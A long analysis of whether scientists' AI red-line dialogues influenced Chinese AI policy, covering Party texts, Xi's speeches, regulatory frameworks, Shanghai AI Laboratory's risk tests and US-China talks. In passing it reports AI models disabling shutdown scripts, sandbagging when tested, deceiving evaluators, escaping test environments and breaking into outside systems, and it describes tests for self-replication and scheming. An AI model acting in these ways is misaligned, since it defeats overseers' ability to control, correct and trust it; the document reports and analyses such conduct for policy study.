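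The Party's study guide, compiled by publishing houses under its propaganda and personnel departments, includes a question on why China needs to regulate AI safety. The answer lists more ordinary risks: changes to employment, effects on law and social ethics, invasions of privacy, and challenges to the norms of international relations. It also warns of dangers that are hard to foresee and rejects developing first and governing later. It does not mention weapons, self-replication or loss of control, although the Beijing signatories had presented their red lines to Chinese officials only four months before the plenum.

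Sheehan found that a follow-up article in *People's Daily* called for research into "frontier safety technology" and for large general-purpose models to be controllable, while the study guide emphasized layoffs and data leaks. Officials might therefore have prepared for different risks depending on which they read.

There is no good evidence that the dialogues influenced the plenum's clause, though they could have. The clause contains none of the five limits, and no IDAIS signatory is known to have helped draft it. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) traces the proposed oversight system to the Global AI Governance Initiative, which predates the scientists' first statement. The study guide cites other precedents, including American safety standards, European regulation and the British summit, but not the dialogues.

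### How the Politburo studied AI in April 2025

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, its first on the subject since 2018. An anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese politics and technology, explains that Party officials choose the expert who lectures at such sessions and help prepare the lecture to fit the leader's priorities. One professor spent more than three months preparing, and there can be three rehearsals. The purpose is usually to settle and publicise the leader's view, not to develop new policy.

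A phrase from a study session can still end up in ministry documents. In 2021 the industry ministry issued blockchain guidelines that quoted a 2019 study session. An adviser who got a red line into Xi's remarks might therefore see it in ministry documents within a couple of years.

Zheng Nanning, the lecturer in 2025, signed none of the first four IDAIS statements. His clearest connection to a signatory is that he and Xue Lan both belonged to the science ministry's AI advisory committee in 2017. According to Xinhua, Zheng explained the subject and made suggestions for future work, so he had an opportunity to propose measures on risk. His suggestions are not public.

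Zheng, who specialises in computer vision and pattern recognition, was not an obvious choice to warn about frontier models. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, noted that he had rarely discussed large models in public. In *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI*, DigiChina's collection of expert comments, Helen Toner of Georgetown University took his selection as a sign that the Politburo was not especially interested in the newest kinds of AI. She also found the published summary very similar to earlier Party messages.

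Most of Xi's remarks concerned chips, software, data and industrial uses of AI. When he called for "independent and controllable" hardware and software, he meant that China should not depend on foreign suppliers, though safety researchers might mistake "controllable" for a reference to AI safety.

Xi said AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges" and asked for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response systems. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI told DigiChina that Chinese leaders had not previously called AI risks unprecedented, and that a whole paragraph on safety was rare in a summary of this kind. But Xi did not say which AI systems were dangerous or what they might do.

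### The argument that advisers shaped the phrase

The ChinaTalk contributor thought the call for monitoring, warning and emergency response was closer to CnAISDA's Paris document, with its early-warning thresholds, than to earlier Party policy. The contributor concluded that the thinking of experts such as Yao and Xue was "finding resonance at the very top of the Party hierarchy".

According to the same article, Xue had lectured at Politburo study sessions three times, most recently in 2019. Those sessions were a possible route for his advice to reach Party leaders, but they don't show that anyone consulted him in 2025.

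Scott Singer, who later co-wrote the Carnegie study of CnAISDA, went further in his comments for DigiChina, saying the session showed that the association was gaining "meaningful influence". He also believed that Xi had borrowed the description of AI as a "global public good" from international statements such as the one from Venice. By June, he and his co-authors wrote only that the association might be influencing the leadership.

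The argument about public goods fails when the Chinese texts are compared. Xi called AI an *international* public good (*guoji*), while the Chinese version of the Venice statement uses *global* (*quanqiu*). The ChinaTalk contributor noticed the difference and blamed Xinhua's English translation for hiding it. The meaning differs too, since the Venice signatories meant protection from AI's dangers, whereas Xi was describing the benefits AI could bring to poorer countries.

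Xi's remarks also resemble the Paris document less in Chinese, because the Chinese version lacks the thresholds and shares little with his remarks beyond *yujing* (early warning). Xi did not say what level of capability would trigger a warning or what a developer would then have to do.

### Where the phrase had appeared before

Similar wording is common in other fields, which suggests that Xi's phrase did not come from the dialogues. The table compares Xi's phrase with passages in the 2024 plenum decision and the Party's study guide.

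| Text | Subject | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Plenum decision, 2024 | Disease | Monitoring and early warning, risk assessment, investigation, testing, emergency response, treatment |
| Plenum decision, 2024 | National security | Risk monitoring and early warning |
| Plenum decision, 2024 | Biosafety | Supervision, early warning, prevention and control |
| Study guide to the decision | National security | Risk monitoring, analysis, early warning and handling |
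| Study guide to the decision | Climate | Observation, prediction and early warning, with emergency measures linked to weather alerts |
| Politburo session, April 2025 | AI | Technical monitoring, risk warning, emergency response |

The entry on disease is the best match because it contains all three steps that Xi listed for AI, in the same order. The study guide also explains that such systems are meant to help the state give warnings and respond quickly instead of reacting to dangers after the event. Someone drafting Xi's remarks could have applied this approach to AI without having heard of red lines.

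There were also precedents closer to AI. Wagner and Zhou acknowledged that Xi's exact phrase was new, but they pointed to similar mechanisms in the 2021 ethical norms from Xue's committee and in the national emergency response plan, which the government revised in February 2025.

Xue's last known Politburo lecture was on emergency management, which complicates the question. He may well have encouraged officials to think about AI as they think about floods and epidemics, but he would have been drawing on expertise he already had. Even a memo from him containing Xi's exact phrase would therefore not necessarily show that the dialogues had influenced policy. To show that, it would have to include something more specific, such as a threshold set below a red line.

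Xi's reliance on stock language explains his wording better than it explains why he applied that wording to AI that spring. AI Safety in China called the passage one of the most specific discussions of AI safety mechanisms in any high-level Chinese document. Something had persuaded the leadership to say more about AI safety than it had at the plenum.

Advisers may have contributed to this, as may DeepSeek's success, which had brought Chinese AI to the leaders' attention that winter. The ChinaTalk contributor suggested that planning for the session might have started in January. If so, officials chose the subject before CnAISDA presented its document in Paris, though they could have revised Xi's remarks afterwards.

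The security services were also interested. Ten days before the session, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay in the Party's main theoretical journal that called for better assessment and prevention of technological risks. AI was the only technology he named in discussing technological change. In February, Lu Chuanying, a scholar who has taken part in the Brookings talks, had argued in a journal managed by *People's Daily* that existential risk from AI belonged on the national security agenda. In April, Lu spoke to the technology company Alibaba and cited Yao and Geoffrey Hinton as scientists who shared this concern.

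Lu's talk shows that Yao's warnings have reached people who write about national security, which is a more believable path to the leadership than a phrase in the Paris document. But Lu was speaking to a company, and there is no evidence that his essay reached the people preparing the session. On present evidence, the April wording cannot be traced to the dialogues, though it is plausible that they influenced the leaders' general level of concern.

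Xi's phrase has since spread through the government. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that the State Council included it in its guidelines for "AI Plus", a programme to expand the use of AI across the economy. Officials who now call for monitoring, warning and emergency response are most likely repeating Xi.

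### The five-year plan

The current five-year plan follows the plenum in treating public safety as part of national security. The contents list of *China’s 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, a bilingual edition, places public safety governance in the same part as economic security and the wider national security system. These headings show how the planners classify risks, but they don't specify what AI developers would have to do.

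The Party had set the plan's priorities in recommendations the previous October. In Geopolitechs' translation of the technology passages, *China's plan for the next five years (2026–2030)*, the recommendations introduce AI under the heading "Digital China" and call for breakthroughs in basic theory and core technologies, and for a better supply of computing power. Sheehan reports that Chinese policy advisers often quote a Party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. Development and safety are not necessarily opposed, but anyone who believes that saying will find it hard to recommend limiting development, even for safety.

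None of this connects the plan to the dialogues. The plan came two years after the Beijing statement, but its treatment of public safety continues an arrangement from the plenum, and its AI priorities resemble those Xi had already given the Politburo.

### Xi's speech in Shanghai

On 17 July 2026 Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. It was his first in-person appearance there since the event began in 2018, according to *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era* (Ma, 2026). The speech, published in English as *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), is mainly about openness, economic growth and help for developing countries. Xi promised those countries 5,000 places on AI training courses. He again described China as a provider of "international public goods", using the same Chinese word for "international" as the year before.

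He devoted one of his four main points to risk. He repeated the call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, asked countries to prevent malicious use, and said AI must remain "always under human control". In the same passage he objected to governments applying the idea of national security too broadly to AI. Near the end he said that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

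Of these statements, Xi's remark about loss of control comes closest to the dialogues' central concern. The timing is consistent with the dialogues having influenced him, and Yao could have conveyed the concern to a member of the Politburo when he spoke with Shanghai's Party secretary a year earlier. But Xi did not mention systems that copy themselves, seek power or deceive their designers, or give any other detail that would distinguish the scientists' version of the danger from anyone else's.

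Government documents are a more likely source for Xi's language. China Media Project reports that a standards committee under the CAC warned in September 2024 that AI might one day compete with humans for control. The committee also had a category of "inherent" risks, and the Chinese text of Xi's speech uses the same word (*neisheng*). The demand for human control is older, and Sheehan points out that Xi's 2023 initiative repeated it from the 2021 norms.

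In the Chinese text, Xi asked countries to strengthen the "bottom line" of safety (*anquan dixian*), which the official translators rendered as "the line of security". The text does not contain the term "red line". A bottom line usually means a minimum standard that the authorities must maintain. It could include a ban on a dangerous ability, but Xi did not say what would fall below the minimum. The phrase is not specific to AI, since the Party's study guide had used it for environmental protection.

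The plenum decision uses the term "redlines" for ecological conservation, where the Party promised to implement a system for managing them. The Party therefore does not object to red lines as a tool of government, but it has not announced anything similar for AI in these statements.

Xue's October essay used two expressions from Xi's July speech, the "bottom line" of safety and the principle of human control. Neither was new, but the essay praised the speech, so Xue was more likely to be following the president than the dialogues.

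## Chinese regulators' risk frameworks and companies' risk thresholds

Xi can insist that AI remain under human control, but developers also need to know what to test for and what to do when a model fails. Chinese regulators, laboratories and companies have begun to provide some of this detail. The CAC has overseen three versions of a national AI risk framework, which includes warnings about several dangers on the Beijing list but sets no binding limits on them. A state-backed laboratory in Shanghai has tested models against its own red lines, and its researchers named the dialogues as a source.

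### Three versions of the national framework

TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, has published a version of the AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, under the CAC's guidance. It presented the first, *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)*, released on 9 September 2024, as a way to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*, Version 1.0 listed the misuse of AI for biological weapons and cyberattacks among the risks, but few of its technical remedies addressed such extreme dangers.

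The drafters also raised loss of control. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), they could not rule out that future AI would obtain outside resources, replicate itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. Two of the Beijing limits, on replication and power seeking, concern the same behaviour. But the drafters described a possible future, which gives companies no requirement to comply with.

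TC260 issued the second version in September 2025 with the CAC's computer emergency response centre. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found that the framework's acknowledgements included leading laboratories and universities, along with companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. The drafters now thought that AI might make a sudden "leap" in intelligence before it replicated itself and sought power. They also proposed more remedies, saying that people should keep the final say at critical stages of an AI system, with circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. To keep terrorists from learning about nuclear, biological, chemical or missile weapons, developers should leave sensitive material out of their training data. Participants in the dialogues made a similar request about training data seven months later, in London.

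Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a CAC data and technology centre among the contributors to the framework's third version, published on 14 September 2026. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes deception as something that has already happened. According to the framework, a model pursuing a goal may take system permissions without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. It cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, deliberately did worse after noticing a test, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores.

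The passage about evaluators resembles the Beijing red line on deception, but it covers any hidden ability, dangerous or not. In the preface, the drafters add that AI has begun to improve itself recursively, and that people should watch whether it will develop beyond what humans can foresee and control.

### What force the framework has

DataGuidance's *China*, a legal overview, describes the first version as neither a law nor a national standard, and the later versions are not binding either. Wen Yuheng, a scholar of AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, compared the third version to a ruler in an interview in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Wen said it is not mandatory, but regulators can measure companies against it. A developer that needs the CAC's goodwill might follow it for that reason.

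Wen's interviewer did mention red lines, but meant things that people may not do when they download and use open-source models. Most of the Beijing limits apply to the system itself, even if its users behave well.

Binding rules are more likely to come through technical standards. In January 2025, TC260 published a draft plan covering 24 current and future standards. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, the plan included a proposed guide to building guardrails against loss of control, though it was unclear whether anyone was working on the guide. Standards for labelling AI-generated content have moved faster, and some are already in effect.

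Ten days after the second version came out, TC260 also invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, lists five grades, from low to "extremely serious" risk. The higher grades could work rather like early-warning thresholds if regulators attached duties to them. But the grade depends on a system's intelligence, purpose and extent of use. A dangerous unreleased model might therefore receive a lower grade than a widely used one, whereas the Venice thresholds would apply to the unreleased model from the start.

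The CAC has been more specific about AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. In May 2026, it and other agencies issued guidelines telling developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, according to The Straits Times. Under the guidelines, users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines are closer to an operating requirement than anything in the first framework, but they still set no capability level at which a developer would have to stop.

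Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* suggests that the CAC uses yearly updates to the framework to keep its influence over AI without issuing new binding laws. The drafters of the third version call innovation the first priority, but a red line has to hold even when it slows innovation. They also want more research into shared rules for catastrophic risks, so regulators may yet adopt red lines.

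### Where the framework's warnings came from

The Venice meeting ended on 8 September 2024, the day before TC260 released the first version of its framework, so the Venice statement came too late to influence it. The Beijing statement was already six months old and could have influenced it.

TC260's framework loosely resembles the Beijing statement. It put replication and power seeking side by side, as the signatories had, but added self-awareness, which is not on the Beijing list, and included none of the conditions distinctive to the Beijing statement. The third version's warning about self-improvement is closest to Zheng Nanning's from July 2025, which used almost the same terms. Zheng is not known to have signed any of the dialogues' statements.

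None of the four advisers is known to have worked on the framework. The acknowledgements list large research laboratories and universities, so a signatory's colleague could well have taken part. Experts in the same field were certainly reading the dialogues' statements. Concordia AI reported that, after the first version of the framework appeared, researchers at Zhongguancun Laboratory, a national laboratory, quoted the Venice meeting in an article interpreting the framework for a journal that a government cybersecurity body oversees. Because they were commenting on a finished text, their article doesn't show that the dialogues influenced that version.

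On deception, the drafters point to industry reports, of which there were many by 2026. The Straits Times mentions two cases from the summer of 2026. In July, escaped OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and in August the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around a British test environment.

Outsiders can sometimes trace experts' influence on the CAC much more easily. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, describe how the regulator published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023 that required all training data and outputs to be true and accurate, which was effectively impossible. Chinese scholars proposed specific changes in public, companies lobbied in private, and the final rules that July reflected many of the scholars' suggestions. Anyone could compare the draft, the proposals and the final rules. No similar record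 exists for the loss-of-control passages, so the dialogues' influence on the framework is plausible but can't be traced. The 2023 experts were also asking the regulator to relax its rules, which is probably easier than asking it to add some.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory's red and yellow lines

The link to IDAIS is far clearer at Shanghai AI Laboratory. *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI should become safer as fast as it becomes more capable, which would produce a 45-degree line on a graph of safety against capability. The red lines lie well below it, where capability far exceeds safety. The researchers, who include the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, credit IDAIS with the red lines, list all five and cite the Beijing statement.

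The researchers also propose a "yellow line", which is their name for the early-warning threshold in the Venice statement. They cite the statement as their source, which is better evidence of the dialogues' influence than any other Chinese text discussed so far offers.

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI turned these ideas into a framework for managing risk. The laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) explains the method and applies it to 18 models. The testers look at where people would use a model, who or what might cause harm with it, and which of its abilities would make the harm possible. A red line is an outcome that nobody should accept, and a yellow line is a specific scenario that could lead to one. In biology, for instance, the yellow line might be an amateur using an unmonitored model to rescue a failed experiment with a dangerous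 virus, and the red line an epidemic.

The testers then set the model tasks that resemble parts of such scenarios. To test for self-replication, they check whether an AI agent can set up a complete working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. In the cyber tests, a model has to break into a server and find a hidden piece of text, or analyse a weakness and write a program that exploits it. The biology tests include finding mistakes in laboratory instructions.

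The results place each model in a green, yellow or red zone. Developers can release a green model as usual and keep monitoring it. A yellow model needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. The developer of a red model should suspend development, deployment or both until the risk has been dealt with.

The table sets the laboratory's test areas against the Beijing limits.

| Beijing limit, March 2024 | Closest test area, July 2025 | Result for the 18 models |
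|---|---|---|
| Replication or self-improvement | Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Replication or self-improvement | Uncontrolled AI research and development | None reached yellow |
| Power seeking | No separate area | Not tested separately |
| Assisting weapon development | Biological and chemical risks | Yellow could not be ruled out for most |
| Cyberattacks | Cyber offence | None reached yellow |
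| Deception | Strategic deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| No counterpart | Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| No counterpart | Collusion between AI agents | No zone assigned |

None of the 18 models crossed a red line. Thirteen were open models, including DeepSeek's and several from Alibaba, and the other five came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Eight could reason step by step before answering, including DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet. In its summary, the laboratory does not say which of these eight reached the yellow zone for self-replication or deception, but it reports that newer models were scoring gradually worse on safety in cyber offence, persuasion and collusion.

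One deception test in the table checks for "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly to hide what it can do. This is very close to the Beijing limit on misleading regulators. The test for uncontrolled research is a poorer match, because it checks for a model that appears to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others, whereas the signatories wanted to stop systems from improving themselves without permission. Power seeking, the vaguest of the five limits, has no test of its own, perhaps because it is so hard to measure.

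The meaning of "red line" has also changed. Most of the Beijing limits ruled out abilities, but the laboratory's red lines are outcomes. Its testers can measure a model's abilities much more easily than they can predict who will use it and where. The yellow lines are therefore more useful in practice, but a finding of "no red lines crossed" is less informative than it would be under the Beijing statement.

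These results are also old for this field, since the laboratory stopped testing on 10 July 2025. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), an update, added 17 harder cyberattack scenarios. Concordia AI runs a separate risk monitor. In August 2026 it announced that the monitor's risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold, according to the headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

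### How much the laboratory owes to the dialogues

The Beijing and Venice dialogues took place early enough to have had an influence. The Shanghai dialogue can't have inspired the deception tests, because it began 12 days after the testing ended.

The red lines could also have reached the laboratory through personal contacts. According to Concordia AI, people from the laboratory took part in the Venice meeting. Two months earlier, Zhou had joined Yoshua Bengio and Zhang Ya-Qin at a forum that Concordia AI hosted in Shanghai. *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a later statement of priorities for safety research, lists all three on its steering committee, along with Xue, Yao, Stuart Russell and Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI (Casper and Mindermann, 2026).

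Western companies are the main alternative to the dialogues as a source, and the more likely source of the general method. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023. According to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the first company began piloting one that September, before the dialogues started. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) dates the first frameworks from Anthropic and OpenAI to late 2023. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) also uses the term "red line", for the point at which a company must stop scaling or deploying a model under its own policy.

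Yang and colleagues also acknowledge this source, describing the yellow line as an extension of policies like Anthropic's. When the laboratory introduces frontier risks in its test report, it cites Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and METR but not the dialogues. Most models reached the yellow zone for persuasion, a risk that is missing from the Beijing list but that OpenAI tracked in its first framework.

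The dialogues' influence can therefore be traced in the 2024 paper, which supplied the five red lines and the thresholds that the laboratory started from. Their contribution to the tests themselves is mixed with that of Western companies. Although the laboratory is state-backed and belongs to CnAISDA, it cannot order another developer to suspend a model, and no regulator is known to have made the laboratory's yellow or red lines compulsory.

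### What seventeen companies promised

On 24 December 2024, the date on the paper by Yang and colleagues, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu AI, endorsed a set of AI Safety Commitments. The AI Industry Alliance, an industry body that works closely with the think tank CAICT, drafted the text. According to Concordia AI, the companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models rigorously, protect their data and infrastructure, be more open to outside oversight, and research the safety of frontier systems, particularly agents and robots.

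The commitments resemble those that companies from several countries made at the Seoul summit seven months earlier, which three Chinese firms signed. Both sets are voluntary and cover transparency and safety research, but the Seoul text puts more weight on defining thresholds for critical risks. The Chinese companies undertook to identify and reduce risks throughout a model's development, which a company can do without deciding what would make it stop. METR lists twelve developers with published frontier safety policies, including one from South Korea and one from the United Arab Emirates but none from China.

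CAICT followed up by asking the companies to report by 15 March 2025 on their safety teams and test data. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, and named OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks as models. The two CAICT staff who signed the Shanghai statement did so seven months after the companies made their commitments. Here the evidence suggests that Seoul and the American companies had more influence than the dialogues.

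China Media Project doubts that the commitments reflect much agreement with foreign developers about catastrophic risk. Ten of the 17 companies also contributed to standards that the CAC released in March 2025, which require developers to test their models with at least 2,000 questions and refresh them monthly. The standards cover 31 main risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". Developers must register a model with the CAC before they can legally launch it, so these tests have consequences that the voluntary commitments lack. A company that already runs thousands of political tests has the staff and procedures to test for other risks too. But so far, the limits that can keep a Chinese model off the market mainly concern the content of its output.

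One developer has since gone further than the 2024 commitments. In November 2026 Z.AI, formerly Zhipu, published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* with Concordia AI (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It adopts the red and yellow lines for cyber offence, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control from a second version of the Shanghai laboratory's framework. Tse, Galeev and colleagues argue that developers of open models should set lower thresholds for action than other developers do, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

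Three employees of Z.AI, a leading Chinese developer, contributed to the document, and the company had sent people to the Venice meeting. The drafters also thank participants in a workshop that Concordia AI held with FAR.AI, the non-profit that once housed the dialogues' organisers. Ideas from Beijing and Venice have therefore reached the document through the laboratory's framework.

The red lines have changed a good deal since the Beijing dialogue, and manipulation now has one of its own. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of the risks that open release makes worse because they see no substantial evidence that it belongs there, but they promise to add it if such evidence appears. That is a defensible reading of the research, but it means that the danger Xue and Yao have stressed most gets the least attention in the framework closest to a Chinese company's own decisions.

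## China's positions at the United Nations and in talks with the United States

A Chinese developer can adopt a red line by itself, but the Beijing signatories also wanted countries to hold one another to red lines. That would require Chinese diplomats to propose limits to other governments or accept them. Before IDAIS had published anything, Chinese diplomats told the United Nations that people must be able to switch AI off. In September 2026, China agreed with the United States to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. But the main public accounts of these statements and talks contain none of the five Beijing limits in recognisable form.

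### Before the first dialogue

On 18 July 2023, Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse". In the extract MIRI reprints, he asked countries to set up ways to warn of risks and respond to them, and to make sure that no risk went beyond human control. He also wanted them to test AI throughout its life cycle, so that people could "press the stop button at critical moments".

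The scientists' first statement, published three and a half months later, also called for a way to stop dangerous systems, but tied its use to a system crossing a red line. Zhang Jun had named no such trigger, and a "critical moment" could be almost anything. Still, a Chinese official who now calls for a stop button is repeating a position the government has already stated.

Zhang Jun's speech asked for AI warning and response mechanisms 21 months before Xi's 2025 call for monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. The speech is therefore a likelier source for Xi's phrase than CnAISDA's Paris document.

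Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences gave the Council a much starker warning that week, saying that AI might cause human extinction in the short term as well as the long term. The dialogues had not yet begun, and Zeng later took part in them.

The Foreign Ministry issued the Global AI Governance Initiative on 20 October 2023, eleven days before the Oxford statement. In it, China supported discussions at the United Nations about an international institution to govern AI. The Venice signatories also proposed an international body eleven months later, so any influence between the two texts on this point would have run from the government's to the signatories'.

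### The Action Plan and the new organisation

By 2025 the dialogues had published three statements, so timing no longer rules them out as a source of China's positions. In January Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned the World Economic Forum in Davos that "reckless competition among countries" would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that everyone ignores. He offered to help draw up "robust rules" under the United Nations. In July Premier Li Qiang called for a global framework with broad consensus as soon as possible.

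The Foreign Ministry published its Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025, the day after the Shanghai dialogue ended. The Shanghai statement is an unlikely source for the plan because officials would have had so little time to revise it. They did have plenty of time to read the earlier Beijing and Venice statements.

In the passage on safety that MIRI quotes, the ministry called for "a widely recognized safety governance framework". The closest proposal in the dialogues' statements is the Beijing one for a global standard, with an international audit to check whether each country's rules meet it. The ministry's phrase calls for wide acceptance of the framework but doesn't specify what it should forbid, so a set of voluntary good practices would satisfy it.

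MIRI's selection is some evidence that the Chinese government has not gone further, because the institute compiled the collection to show that China is willing to cooperate. If the Action Plan had clearly ruled out AI that copies itself or deceives its evaluators, MIRI would have had good reason to quote it. The evidence is indirect, but the collection is broad enough to include speeches by the president, the premier and a vice premier.

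China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that China presents it to developing countries as a way to share AI rather than let a few American companies dominate it. The Venice signatories had instead wanted a body in which national safety authorities would agree on matters such as model registration. The new organisation's members could still agree on such matters, but their rules would not bind the American companies that build the most advanced models.

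Its members may also be reluctant to enforce red lines in the way the scientists proposed. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council in September 2026 that steps taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". A government that expected to fail the audit proposed in Beijing would see losing access to foreign markets as that kind of denial.

### From the Beijing summit to the trade talks

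Accounts differ on what China and the United States agreed to when Xi and President Donald Trump met in Beijing in May 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports an agreement to launch a new round of talks on AI safety. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) says the leaders discussed an official dialogue but did not formalise it. The leaders probably agreed in principle and left the details to their officials.

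Those officials met in New York on 20 September. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work. Four days later China's commerce ministry described the meeting as their first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was not their first AI dialogue overall, since officials from both countries had held AI talks in Geneva in 2024.

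Vice Premier He Lifeng, who is in charge of economic relations with the United States, led the Chinese side, as CCTV News reported in *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). The same round covered tariff cuts, new councils for trade and investment, and the extension of an earlier trade arrangement. The Ministry of Commerce did not name any of the four advisers, or any other scientist, as a participant.

Fu Ying's former ministry, the Foreign Ministry, does not appear to be running the new AI dialogue with the United States, which would give her less of an advantage than she would have had in ordinary diplomacy. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, suggested asking the "competent department", according to Beijing Daily's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应* (2026). Her reply suggests that another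 department is in charge, though she may simply have wanted to avoid the question.

At the White House on 24 September, Xi spoke of a responsibility to "ensure that development of AI is always under human control". He had used the same formula in Shanghai in July, and Xue Lan's committee had used it in 2021. Roytburg thinks the White House statement echoed "nearly word for word" what Yoshua Bengio and other speakers had told the Security Council a day earlier, but Xi did not need to take the formula from them.

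Bengio had called for a stricter standard, AI that "demonstrably remains under our control". Under that standard, somebody has to produce evidence of control, and the Beijing signatories had put that burden on developers. Xi's version leaves open who has to show that people are in control, and to whom. The dialogues' idea of demonstrable control reached the Council through Bengio, one of their Western founders.

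At the end of Xi's visit, the two governments announced that they would set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House announced the same measures but called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, but the Trump administration now uses it for AI in general. This matters when comparing future joint statements with the red lines, because a promise about "super intelligence" may cover nothing more advanced than current chatbots.

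### The incident channel

If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had broken into a Chinese bank instead, officials in Beijing would have wanted to know within hours whether it was an accident or an American attack. The channel is meant for such situations. Sun Chenghao, of Fu's centre at Tsinghua, told Lim and Kok that the channel could become the first mechanism between the two countries designed for an AI crisis, and that it did not require them to trust each other first.

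Sun also wanted designated contacts, rules for classifying incidents and emergency procedures, but none of these was public by mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the governments had not said who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert.

Earlier direct lines between the two countries have not always worked. Lim and Kok recall that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told them that the plan also gave companies no role. That is a serious gap, because a developer will often be the first to know that its model has escaped.

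Even if the incident channel works perfectly, it can't replace the early-warning thresholds from Venice, which would make a developer act before anyone was hurt. A government would normally use the channel after something had gone wrong. Gilad Abiri similarly argued in Caixin, in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

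The fullest Chinese account of what might come next is 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November China-US AI dialogue will discuss"), by a state-media account known in English as Yuyuan Tantian. People connected to the Chinese negotiating team told the account that time had been very short in September and that the two sides planned to take up specific problems in November. It then listed three realistic directions:

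- Agreeing on how to classify and grade AI risks, including which kinds of model behaviour amount to serious loss of control.
- Settling which incidents each side must report, how quickly and with what information, and what happens if it fails to.
- Placing AI within wider exchanges between the two countries, with full Chinese participation and more countries heard.

The first item on the list is the closest that anyone near the Chinese side is known to have come to addressing the question the scientists tried to answer in 2024, though the list is not an official agenda and the account did not attribute it directly to the negotiators. To define serious loss of control, officials would have to decide whether it includes a model that copies itself without permission, or one that hides its abilities from its testers.

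### Whether the November round took place

It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November. Early that month, Bessent told the National Committee on United States-China Relations that work on a new round had begun, according to Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026). On 17 November, EconoTimes reported that neither government had announced a date. A week later, Abiri still described the round as due that month. No participant list has come to light, so it is also unclear whether any of the four advisers was involved.

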